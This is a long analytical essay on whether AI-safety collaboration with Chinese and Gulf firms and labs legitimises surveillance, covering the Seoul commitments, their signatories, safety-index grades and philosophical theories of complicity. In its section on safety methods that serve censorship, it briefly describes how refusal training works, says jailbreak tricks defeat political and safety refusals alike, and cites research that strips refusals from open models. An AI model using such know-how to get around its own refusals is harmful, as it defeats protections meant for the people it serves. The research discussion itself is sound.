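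The research leans against the idea that outside endorsement wins support for Chinese rules in international bodies. Bader and Loughlin report that in this century authoritarian practices have spread mainly because rulers wanted to stay in power, and less because they admired a foreign model. They also find that attraction is neither necessary nor sufficient for one government to copy another. A president who wants to censor the internet can study China's methods whether or not AI researchers like Yoshua Bengio visit Beijing. Democratic governments that are undecided about WAICO might care more about China's reputation, but no study has tested whether they do.

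**Less pressure over abuses.** This harm has been tested most directly, and the result does not support the critics. At the end of the TikTok experiment, Incerti and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen killings and condemned the Chinese government. People who had just watched pro-China influencers liked China better as a result, but were as willing to sign as everyone else. One click on a petition is a weak measure of political commitment, and participants watched only four minutes of video. Still, the result shows that people can think better of China without becoming more forgiving of its government's crimes.

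Pressure from other governments is a separate question. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report about Xinjiang. This serious failure of pressure came a year before the Bletchley summit. Several of the governments that voted with China had large loans or investments from it, and others do not want the council to examine their own prisons. Given these motives, a scientist's signature is unlikely to have changed the count. The Rwandan example is more worrying because Western diplomats freely chose to look away. If AI safety engagement has a similar effect, it will probably be on officials who keep quiet about Xinjiang because they want Beijing's cooperation on AI. That harm would come from needing Beijing, and it could happen even if the officials' opinion of its government did not improve.

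### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could recruit officials, parliamentary aides and government technology buyers in countries that deal with both Beijing and Washington, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, along with a separate group of AI researchers. Participants would read one of three versions of a short news report about an AI safety statement. In the first, only Chinese scientists have signed the statement. The second keeps the text and the Chinese names but adds several Western laureates, and the third also adds a sentence condemning mass surveillance. A control group would read about something else.

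The important comparison is between the first two versions because they differ only in the endorsement. The third version would show whether the condemnation protects against legitimation or, as some critics might expect, makes the Chinese signatories look even better.

Participants would then answer separate questions about the Chinese government, its approach to regulating AI and the particular institutions that signed. Next, they would make some choices, for example between pairs of imaginary camera suppliers that differ in price, financing, human rights record and whether their chief scientist has signed a safety statement alongside a Nobel laureate. From these choices, the researchers could estimate how large a discount a supplier without the signature would need to offer to make up for lacking it. They should repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that has disappeared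 by then is unlikely to influence a purchase that takes a year.

Recruitment would be the main problem. Detecting a modest effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) takes about 400 people per version, and busy officials rarely answer surveys. The supplier-choice task needs fewer people because each person makes several choices. In the experiment on aid professionals, 108 people making six choices each were enough to estimate most effects to within about six percentage points.

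Researchers could also follow Goldsmith and colleagues and survey specialists just before and just after a real statement. The scientists' 2025 meeting in Shanghai would have been a bad occasion because WAIC opened the day after it ended and nobody could have separated the two effects. The London meeting in April 2026 would have been better.

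## What did listed and surveillance-linked firms gain by signing safety commitments?

Companies also sign safety documents, and they have more to gain commercially than scientists do. If a laureate's signature might help a camera supplier win a contract, the supplier's own name on a list published by two governments ought to help more. Two sets of commitments allow a rough check of this, one from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the other from a Chinese industry body that December. The United States had already blacklisted some of the companies that signed, and it blacklisted others within weeks.

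### What the Seoul commitments ask of a company

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered promises. Each company promises to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. It also promises to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it can't. It will make staff responsible for this work and report publicly on its progress, except for commercial secrets and details that would be dangerous to publish. The only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework, a document that sets all this out, before the Paris summit in February 2025.

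The commitments do not mention surveillance or human rights. They apply only to general-purpose models that rival the most advanced ones, so a company could keep every promise while selling face-recognition cameras to the police. A frontier model used to read a whole population's messages would be covered, because companies must consider foreseeable misuse, and a signatory could choose to declare that use an intolerable risk. But companies are also supposed to consult their home governments, as appropriate, about the thresholds for intolerable risk, and the Chinese government is unlikely to classify its own monitoring of citizens that way.

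### The signatories that raised questions

Zhipu AI, a Tsinghua University spin-off now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed in Seoul. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing two months earlier. On 16 January 2025, eight months after Seoul, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. The one-sentence justification in the Federal Register (2025) is that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, with no example given. Officials will review applications to export to these companies with a presumption of denial.

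Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said the listing would make little difference to its business because it owned all the core technology it needed, according to Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. An outsider can't tell who is right about the military work from one sentence of accusation and one of denial, and the accusation isn't about surveillance in any case.

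G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has a closer reported link to surveillance. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular messaging app with ties to the group, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. ToTok's founders denied this. American officials later worried more about G42's ties to China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and in January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. G42 said it was removing the Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese holdings.

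That seems to have satisfied the US government. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, under assurances that both governments backed. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined G42 in planning a vast data centre in Abu Dhabi, and that November the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced chips to G42.

The other Emirati signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a state research centre best known for its openly released Falcon models. When it signed, the government council above it was run by Faisal Al Bannai. He had earlier founded DarkMatter, a company that Reuters connected in 2019 with hacking activists and journalists for the Emirati state. MiniMax, one of two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul list in February 2025, also has a link through one person's past work. Its founder, Yan Junjie, used to be chief technology officer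 of the "smart city" business at SenseTime, the face-recognition firm on the Entity List, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). His old job is weak evidence about MiniMax, which makes chatbots and general-purpose models. The other Chinese company, 01.AI, was founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, and is even harder to describe as surveillance-linked.

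### How Britain presented them

The British government, which hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, treated the foreign companies as a selling point. Its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute before any American company. Rishi Sunak called it a world first that so many leading AI companies from so many parts of the globe had agreed to the same commitments. Executives from Zhipu, G42 and the institute each had a paragraph in the release, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, wrote of "paving the way for a future where AI benefits all of humanity".

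In the release, Yoshua Bengio, Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang also welcomed the commitments, although Bengio added that regulation would have to accompany them. Nobody quoted in the release mentioned surveillance.

Here a democratic government both signaled acceptance and publicized it, so the first two premises of the legitimation argument hold. G42 could quote the British government's website, whereas Chinese state media had to place Hinton's words next to a policy to make use of him.

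Journalists did ask the government whether the promises were worth much. Three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release had reportedly not yet done so. When Computer Weekly raised this with the technology ministry, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

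Three weeks after Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List, Britain's Labour government added two more Chinese companies to the list of Seoul signatories it had inherited from Sunak, and kept Zhipu on it. The update log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one change since publication, the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025. They were MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, according to MLex (2025), which asked the ministry for comment and got no reply. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) had predicted, as its headline suggests, that the listing would damage cooperation.

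Britain had a reasonable case for keeping Zhipu on the page. The Entity List is an American trade measure, and a company's safety promises matter more if it does help an army build AI. But the government could have made that case in a sentence beside Zhipu's name. Without one, readers of the page had no way to know there was anything to explain.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight, and support research on advanced risks.

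Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that much of the Chinese text's wording resembles Seoul's and some of it is identical. The main difference is that the Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models and much less on thresholds, so a company that signs it doesn't have to name a level of danger at which it would stop. Singer suggests that Beijing, which wants AI to lift the economy, may have thought such thresholds too restrictive.

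The signatories included these nine.

| Company | On a US list when it signed? | Reported police or censorship work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes, Entity List since 2019 | Camera and data systems for police in China and abroad |
| iFlytek | Yes, Entity List since 2019, over Xinjiang | Voice recognition for police |
| Tencent | No, but on the Pentagon's list two weeks later | Censors messages on its app WeChat |
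| Zhipu | No, but on the Entity List three weeks later | Filters political content in its chatbot |
| Alibaba | No | Its cloud unit tested software that could pick out Uyghur faces |
| Baidu | No | Censors its search results |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI | No | Filter political content in their chatbots |

Huawei and iFlytek are the clear cases of surveillance-linked firms. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek was helping the Ministry of Public Security build a national voice database. Alibaba's case is more disputed, because the company said no customer had ever used the face-recognition feature and that it had removed the ethnic label. The rest mostly censor their own services. Chinese law requires this of anyone who offers a search engine, messaging app or chatbot to the public, so censorship does little to distinguish one company from another.

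The audience for these signatures, unlike the Seoul ones, was the Chinese government. The think tank behind the project, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the industry ministry, and it asked every signatory to report on its safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance foreshadowed China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed was therefore showing its future regulator that it would cooperate. Any standing it gained was with domestic officials, who already know what iFlytek sells to the police and in some cases are the customers. This gives little support to the criticism that safety pledges launder these firms' reputations abroad.

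### Who kept the promises

The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework makes compliance easy to check. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. One of them, G42, published its framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The framework sets thresholds for models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute weren't on METR's list.

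*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) judged compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy everywhere and said no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The domestic pledge fared a little better. Chinese companies renewed it in Shanghai in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks, though DeepSeek did not take part. The most detailed Chinese framework so far came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, rather than from any of the companies discussed here.

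The best-known independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose president, Max Tegmark, spoke on Sanders's panel. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) found a clear gap between the top three American developers and the rest, including Zhipu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) covers nine companies on 37 indicators, with grades from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

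| Company | Signed Seoul? | Signed the Chinese pledge? | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Yes | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | No | F (0.65) | D |
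| DeepSeek | No | Yes | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba make the most informative comparison because both are Chinese and signed the domestic pledge, but only Zhipu signed in Seoul. Their scores are a hundredth of a point apart. Two companies can't prove much, and the index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments that might have favoured Zhipu slightly. Still, one would expect a bigger gap if signing in Seoul had changed how Zhipu works. Reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's questionnaire. They also noted that it had no published framework 16 months after the deadline, and that its grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than any lead of its own. They described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

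Western signatories also have poor records. The French company Mistral came last. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes come close to abandoning the most demanding promise in the Seoul text.

The seven reviewers who gave these grades included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Zeng Yi, who have all taken part in IDAIS or the Sanders panel. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell how harshly each reviewer graded. But engagement didn't stop this group from publishing failing and near-failing grades for Chinese companies under their own names.

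In July 2025, a Chinese government think tank also released test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the results were anonymous, so they are almost no use to customers, though the ministry can still use them.

### Did a signature help anyone?

Signing did not keep these firms off U.S. government lists. Zhipu had already signed both pledges when the Commerce Department listed it. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in the same month (TechCentral, 2025), about two weeks after Tencent endorsed the domestic commitments. Huawei was still on the Entity List in January 2025, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). This is roughly what one should expect, because pledges about runaway AI don't address accusations of military ties.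 It suggests that American officials weren't treating the pledges as evidence that the firms were trustworthy.

Zhipu has hardly tried to use its signature as a credential. It had an obvious opportunity in its statement on the day it learned that the United States had listed it. The statement, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* translates in full, mentions "the highest safety standards" but not the Seoul commitments. Geopolitechs itself adds that Zhipu signed them. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), which Zhipu issued under its legal name after floating on the Hong Kong stock exchange, gives investors a timeline of the company's milestones. The timeline lists only the founding and 11 product and model releases. If the signature were a valuable credential, a company under American sanctions would surely have included it.

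Investors in Zhipu didn't seem to need reassurance about safety. The company raised about $4 billion by selling new shares in July 2026, six months after its flotation, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a D- that same month.

Few companies wanted the credential, which is another sign of its low value. Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese developers before the summit and that only Zhipu signed. Some may have been waiting to see what Beijing thought, so this doesn't prove that they saw no benefit, but it makes it unlikely that Chinese firms were eager for Western respectability.

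If any company gained, it was probably G42. In the spring of 2024 it was trying to convince Washington that it could be trusted with American technology, and signing alongside Microsoft, Google and OpenAI suited that campaign. It also published the framework it had promised, which it could show to anyone who asked. But Microsoft had invested a month before Seoul, so the signature can't have caused that deal, and later deals depended on chips, money and keeping Chinese equipment out. At most, the signature made G42 slightly easier to defend in public as a partner, and nobody has shown that it did even that. G42 is still a better test of the legitimation argument than Zhipu.

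### Should a pledge on catastrophic risk also cover human rights?

One reading of this record is that a safety pledge with nothing about surveillance lets a company look responsible without giving up anything that hurts people now. The British press release supports that reading, because a reader who knew G42 only from its paragraph there would have thought well of the company.

The opposing view is that excluding such firms would exempt developers of powerful models from the only safety promises there are. When Singer wrote, Zhipu ranked third among China's suppliers of language models to business, and its military ties would not make an uncontrollable model any less dangerous. This argument was stronger in May 2024, because Chinese developers have since made promises at home to a ministry that can punish them. By not signing the Seoul commitments, they would now mainly avoid the duty to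 name a threshold at which they would stop. That duty is the most valuable part of the text, but Zhipu hasn't yet carried it out.

Both sides tend to exaggerate what a signature does. Signing brought Zhipu little detectable prestige and did little to make anyone else safer. The clearest benefit is indirect. The Seoul text apparently served as a model for the Chinese one, though that could have happened without Zhipu's signature. A smaller benefit is that critics can quote the promise. AI Frontiers could say that Zhipu had failed to keep its Seoul commitments, but it could not say the same of Alibaba, which had not signed them.

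There is a case for adding a human rights clause to the Seoul text even on narrow safety grounds. Some researchers count a dictatorship made permanent by AI among the worst things the technology could cause, and a model able to read every message in a country would be a step towards it. On that view, the lack of such a clause is a gap in the text's account of severe risk.

The practical objection to such a clause is that Chinese companies couldn't honestly sign it. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and its rules on chatbots require political filtering. A promise to refuse such work would either drive these companies away or produce signatures that everyone knew to be false. False signatures would be worse than the present situation, because they would give customers an untrue assurance about surveillance where today they get none. This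 worry is realistic because several signatories failed to publish a document by a given date, which is about the easiest promise to keep and to check.

Arms control offers a precedent for keeping safety commitments separate from human rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes countries with terrible prisons, and few people think it would work better without them. Companies also have a separate human rights standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which asks them to find out whether their products contribute to abuses. But the comparison with arms control makes the Seoul commitments look stronger than they are, because they are voluntary and the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

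A more promising change would be to require companies to disclose how much of their revenue comes from police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. Signatories already agree to report what their models should and shouldn't be used for. The governments that publish the list of signatories could print the revenue figures next to the names and note which companies have missed the deadline for a framework. In its report for investors, Zhipu mentions "public-sector entities" among its customers but gives no details. Companies wouldn't have to defy their own governments over whom they serve, and the rule would apply equally to American signatories with defence contracts. Some Chinese companies would probably refuse, if only on grounds of state secrecy. Very little would have been lost if Zhipu had refused in 2024, since by June 2026 it still hadn't published the framework it had signed up to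 produce.

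## When is a scientist complicit in, or tainted by, an institution's repression?

Zhipu's signature in Seoul seems to have done little for its reputation, but some critics would still object to the companies that signed beside it, because they think the partnership itself is wrong. Philosophers discuss this kind of wrong as complicity or moral taint. Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong, through contributing to it or sharing in its purpose. Moral taint is a stain that supposedly comes from association with wrongdoing, even without any contribution to it. A scientist accused of complicity can try to show that the police gained nothing from her work, but that defence doesn't answer a charge of taint.

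### Does an accomplice have to make a difference?

Groups do much of the serious harm in the world, and each member can often say truthfully that it would have happened without him. As Levine describes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, this is a problem for most people's assumption that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. A system for monitoring a whole province is an example of group harm. It needs camera makers, programmers, police officers and the researchers whose papers the programmers read, but it could lose almost any one of them and still operate.

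Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where no single aircrew changed the outcome much. In his view, each airman is still accountable because he meant to do his part in the raid.

On this view, a person can be complicit even if their help makes no difference. Kutz describes a New Zealander, Larkin, who overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. He arrived too late, but Kutz thinks he would have been an accomplice if he had been on time, even though the men neither knew about him nor needed him. Kutz applies the same reasoning to the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending abusive interrogations after 2001.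 The lawyers gave the abuse cover, though much of it would probably have happened anyway.

The lawyers resemble the scientists critics worry about, who might also help legitimize something they don't carry out themselves. But the lawyers knew what they were justifying. A scientist who signs a statement about runaway AI intends to help prevent a disaster, not to help monitor anyone. So she isn't complicit on Kutz's account, even though it requires less causation than rival accounts. On the same account, there is a stronger case for calling someone complicit if she joins a laboratory set up to analyse police video, even if the police never use her algorithm.

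John Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher, takes the opposite side in *Complicity and Causality* (2007). He argues that accomplices always make a causal difference through the person who commits the wrong. On his view, an attempt to help that has no effect may be wrong, but it isn't complicity.

A hard case for Gardner is help that worked but wasn't needed, such as tools lent to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner argues that the lender has to answer for the burglary that took place because her tools assisted it. She can cite the burglary that would have happened otherwise in her defence only if avoiding it was among her reasons for lending the tools. He says the same about an arms dealer who pleads that someone else would have sold the guns. The plea sounds weak because the dealer wasn't selling guns to keep other dealers out of the market.

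AI researchers may also make the arms dealer's argument, saying that the laboratory would have found another co-author or read the method in a published paper. If Gardner is right, that defence is open to a researcher who joined to steer the laboratory away from police work and had a realistic chance of doing so, but not to one who joined for the data.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, are nearer to Gardner. In a short summary of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they say that an accomplice's act must contribute to the wrong or at least be capable of contributing. Involvement that could have no effect is something less than complicity. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists the kinds of involvement that may or may not count as complicity under this test, including "consorting", or keeping close company with a wrongdoer. Dinner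 with the director of a police supplier is only consorting unless it encourages him to continue, in which case it is complicity.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward argues that causation can explain most of the standard cases, but allows that people can also be liable because of how their agency is related to someone else's.

### Three scientists and a formula

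Lepora and Goodin's main contribution is to treat complicity as a matter of degree. As Reagle writes it out, their formula is:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is how blameworthy the act of complicity is. BF is how bad the main wrong is. RF is how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. CF is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether she could reverse it. SP is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

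The numbers below are invented. Badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 10, and the other two factors from 0 to 1. All three scientists work with the same laboratory, which supplies the police and also builds a chatbot.

| | Co-author on face recognition | Co-author on model evaluation | Co-signatory of a safety statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wrong | Police tracking of a minority | Political censorship by the chatbot | Police tracking of a minority |
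| Badness (BF) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness (CB) | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 |

The first scientist voluntarily helps the laboratory identify people in poor-quality video, and she could have found out who its customers are with a few minutes of searching online. The second measures how reliably the chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The laboratory can use the same method to check that the chatbot refuses political requests, but that use is harder to foresee, and the laboratory still has to write the political questions itself. The third signs a statement about keeping AI under human control.

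In real cases, people will mostly argue about the contribution factor, because small changes to it reverse the ranking. If the face-recognition paper only slightly improves a method that every police supplier already has, its contribution might be 0.01, which would lower the first scientist's score to 0.08, below the evaluator's. If showing the statement to a city government helps the laboratory sell cameras, a contribution of 0.01 would raise the signatory's score to 0.05, though nobody has shown that an endorsement ever decided such a sale.

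Shared purpose can outweigh everything else. If the first scientist wants the police to track the minority, a value of 5 for shared purpose adds 4 points, five times what her paper added. If this part of the formula is read literally, an onlooker who approves of the tracking and does nothing would also be to blame. Lepora and Goodin can't mean that, since they don't count people who contribute nothing as complicit, so the formula has to apply only to those who have contributed something.

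The badness factor measures how wrong an act is, not how much the person who did it is to blame. georgia15's blog post *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)* reproduces the book's example of Sam, who makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. A Chinese engineer who builds a political filter because the law requires it partly shares Jim's excuse, but her foreign co-author, who could have turned the project down, does not.

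A high score doesn't prove that the scientist made the wrong choice. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, although it remains wrong in itself. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, for example, aid agencies fed refugee camps in Zaire where many of the killers were in charge and took a share of the supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November, while other sections stayed longer. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed may have acted rightly, but they were still responsible for the help their aid gave the killers.

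A safety researcher could likewise admit that her evaluation method helps censors a little and argue that it prevents something worse. But she would need to explain why she couldn't get the same benefit by working with a different laboratory.

### Safety methods that also serve censorship

The evaluator's case is plausible. To make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, developers usually list the subjects it must avoid, write many questions about each, and train the model to refuse rather than answer. They may also remove texts on those subjects from the training data and add a separate filter that blocks forbidden questions and answers. Testers then try to trick the model, and the developers fix the gaps. The procedure works the same way for any subject, so a developer can use it to block questions about the Tiananmen killings instead of nerve gas.

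Chinese rules require something very similar. In 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards from the Cyberspace Administration. The standards were released that March and took effect in November. Developers must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they should update every month. The tests must cover 31 risks. Some of these would appear on a Western list too, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list.

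An organisation that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which it marketed as a supplement to the standard. The questions test whether a model will say that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity, and that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism and extremism.

The China Media Project then asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's answers named none and praised the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's answer named some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. To a question about Taiwan from the sample set, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing as a democratisation process there.

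Asking three models a few questions is a small test, and it can't show which technique produced which answer. The standard is better evidence because it lists the techniques. It also shows that the same people work on both kinds of safety. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with foreign researchers.

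This is the most concrete reason to worry about complicity in safety work, but it doesn't show that Chinese censors learned anything from foreigners. Chinese companies were filtering search results and messages long before they had chatbots, and anyone can read the main papers on training models to refuse, so one more foreign co-author usually adds little. By Gardner's test, she would be complicit only if the company used what she gave it.

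How much a scientist contributes to repression depends on the kind of safety work she does. A censor would gain most from research on making refusals hard to get around, because the tricks that make a chatbot discuss Xinjiang are much the same as those that make it explain nerve agents. Research on how models work inside could help either censors or their opponents. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues switched off refusals in a range of open models by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. Opponents of censorship can also retrain a model, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would answer questions on subjects China censors.

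Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, or would try to escape its developers' control, are much less useful to a censor. A researcher can contribute a good deal less to repression by choosing such a subject, which is one reason the topic matters when deciding the terms of engagement.

### Collaborations with surveillance-linked laboratories

The best-documented collaborations were not about safety. In June 2018, MIT's computer science laboratory announced a five-year research agreement with the voice-recognition company iFlytek. Human Rights Watch had published a report on the company's work with police the year before, so MIT could easily have known about that work when it signed.

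iFlytek went on the Entity List in October 2019, and MIT ended the agreement the following February. Wired, which reported the break, said that MIT had by then introduced stricter reviews of projects with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. According to the same report, iFlytek had chosen existing MIT projects to fund and received no special access to data or code. If so, MIT may have contributed very little to surveillance through the research. The company gained an association with a famous university, and MIT gained money, which raises a different problem from the one Gardner had in mind.

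The genetics cases involve a much more direct contribution. Yves Moreau, an engineer who works on genetic data at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, has campaigned for years against research that uses DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans. Police in Xinjiang had collected samples from millions of people, sometimes during what officials called free health checks. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Chinese police scientists had compared Uyghur DNA with samples that a Yale geneticist had given them. The geneticist said he had believed the police scientists were following the usual consent rules. Thermo Fisher, an American manufacturer, announced that year that it would stop selling its DNA identification equipment in Xinjiang.

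Moreau's main method is to write to journals and ask how the authors obtained consent. People who live under mass detention can hardly refuse a police officer who wants their blood, so a signed form is little proof of consent. In 2021 he raised concerns about a group of papers in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, and several of its editors resigned over the journal's slow response. The publisher, Wiley, retracted 18 papers in February 2024, citing inconsistencies between the research and the consent documents.

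A retraction removes the scientific credit but leaves the samples where they are. Even so, Moreau's campaign is a good model for critics of AI research. He identifies a particular paper, a particular wrong in how the authors made it, and someone who can correct it, without needing to show that the paper improved anyone's opinion of the Chinese police.

At least one similar case involves face recognition. A researcher at Curtin University in Australia co-authored a 2018 paper on telling Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart, which used photographs of students in the Chinese city of Dalian. Wiley retracted the paper in 2021 at Curtin's request. The paper is about as close as academic work comes to the first column of the table, and a realistic contribution factor might be higher than 0.1, since software that sorts faces by ethnicity has few harmless uses.

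Studies of co-authorship suggest that many more collaborations continue. In late 2025 Strategy Risks, a research firm, and the Human Rights Foundation published a report on two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. They found thousands of papers that the two had written with researchers abroad, including some at leading Western universities. They also linked the laboratories to CETC, the state electronics group that built the data platform used by police in Xinjiang. (The Shanghai institute is a different body from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting.)

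Counts of joint papers are a good guide to how common collaboration is, but they don't measure complicity well, because a paper on reading medical scans counts as much as one on tracking pedestrians from one camera to another.

A researcher can contribute to surveillance without having a Chinese co-author. In a 2025 Nature study, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference, along with the patents that cited them. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and many of the papers came from American universities and companies. Someone who works on tracking people and refuses every Chinese partner may still help police in China and elsewhere by publishing. Collaboration can also provide trained students and practical know-how, which a published paper doesn't, but the subject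 of the research probably matters more than who the co-authors are.

### Taint, when nothing is contributed

Even if the co-signatory in the table contributes nothing, many people would feel uneasy about a photograph of her beside the laboratory's director, and some philosophers think the unease is justified. Appiah's essay *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991), which dates from the years of the campaign against apartheid, discusses how a connection with other people's wrongs might pollute someone who isn't to blame for them. Marina Oshana extends the idea to connections nobody chose, such as a family's history. She thinks shame and a wish to atone are fitting in such cases, even though the person has done nothing careless or malicious.

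Hudson (1993), in *Collective Responsibility and Moral Vegetarianism*, applies the idea of taint to harms that no single person can affect. He calculates that the three dollars he spends on chicken wings every other week make no difference to factory farming, so he can't object to his own purchase on the ground that it causes suffering. He suggests that taint still gives him a moral reason to abstain, though it doesn't oblige him to. If that is right, a scientist can have a reason to stay out of the photograph that is outweighed by a stronger reason to appear in it.

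In 1973, Bernard Williams described a scientist whose refusal to take a job might make things worse. George is a chemist with a family to support, and the only job he can find is in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out George's integrity, because George would have to treat one of his deepest commitments as just another preference to be added up.

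George resembles a researcher who considers joining a surveillance-linked laboratory in the hope of restraining it from within. He is less like the co-signatory, who signs something she believes, because he would have to spend his days on work he abhors.

The other argument for keeping away is that association itself expresses something. Bennett (2023), in *Desert and Dissociation*, compares keeping one's distance from a wrongdoer with thanking someone or mourning. These acts acknowledge that something important has happened, and are appropriate even when they change nothing. Someone who carries on as normal beside a wrongdoer fails to respond to the wrong, which Bennett thinks can make him complicit in it. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* makes a related point about the law, where an accomplice gives moral support to a crime whether or not he helped to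 cause it.

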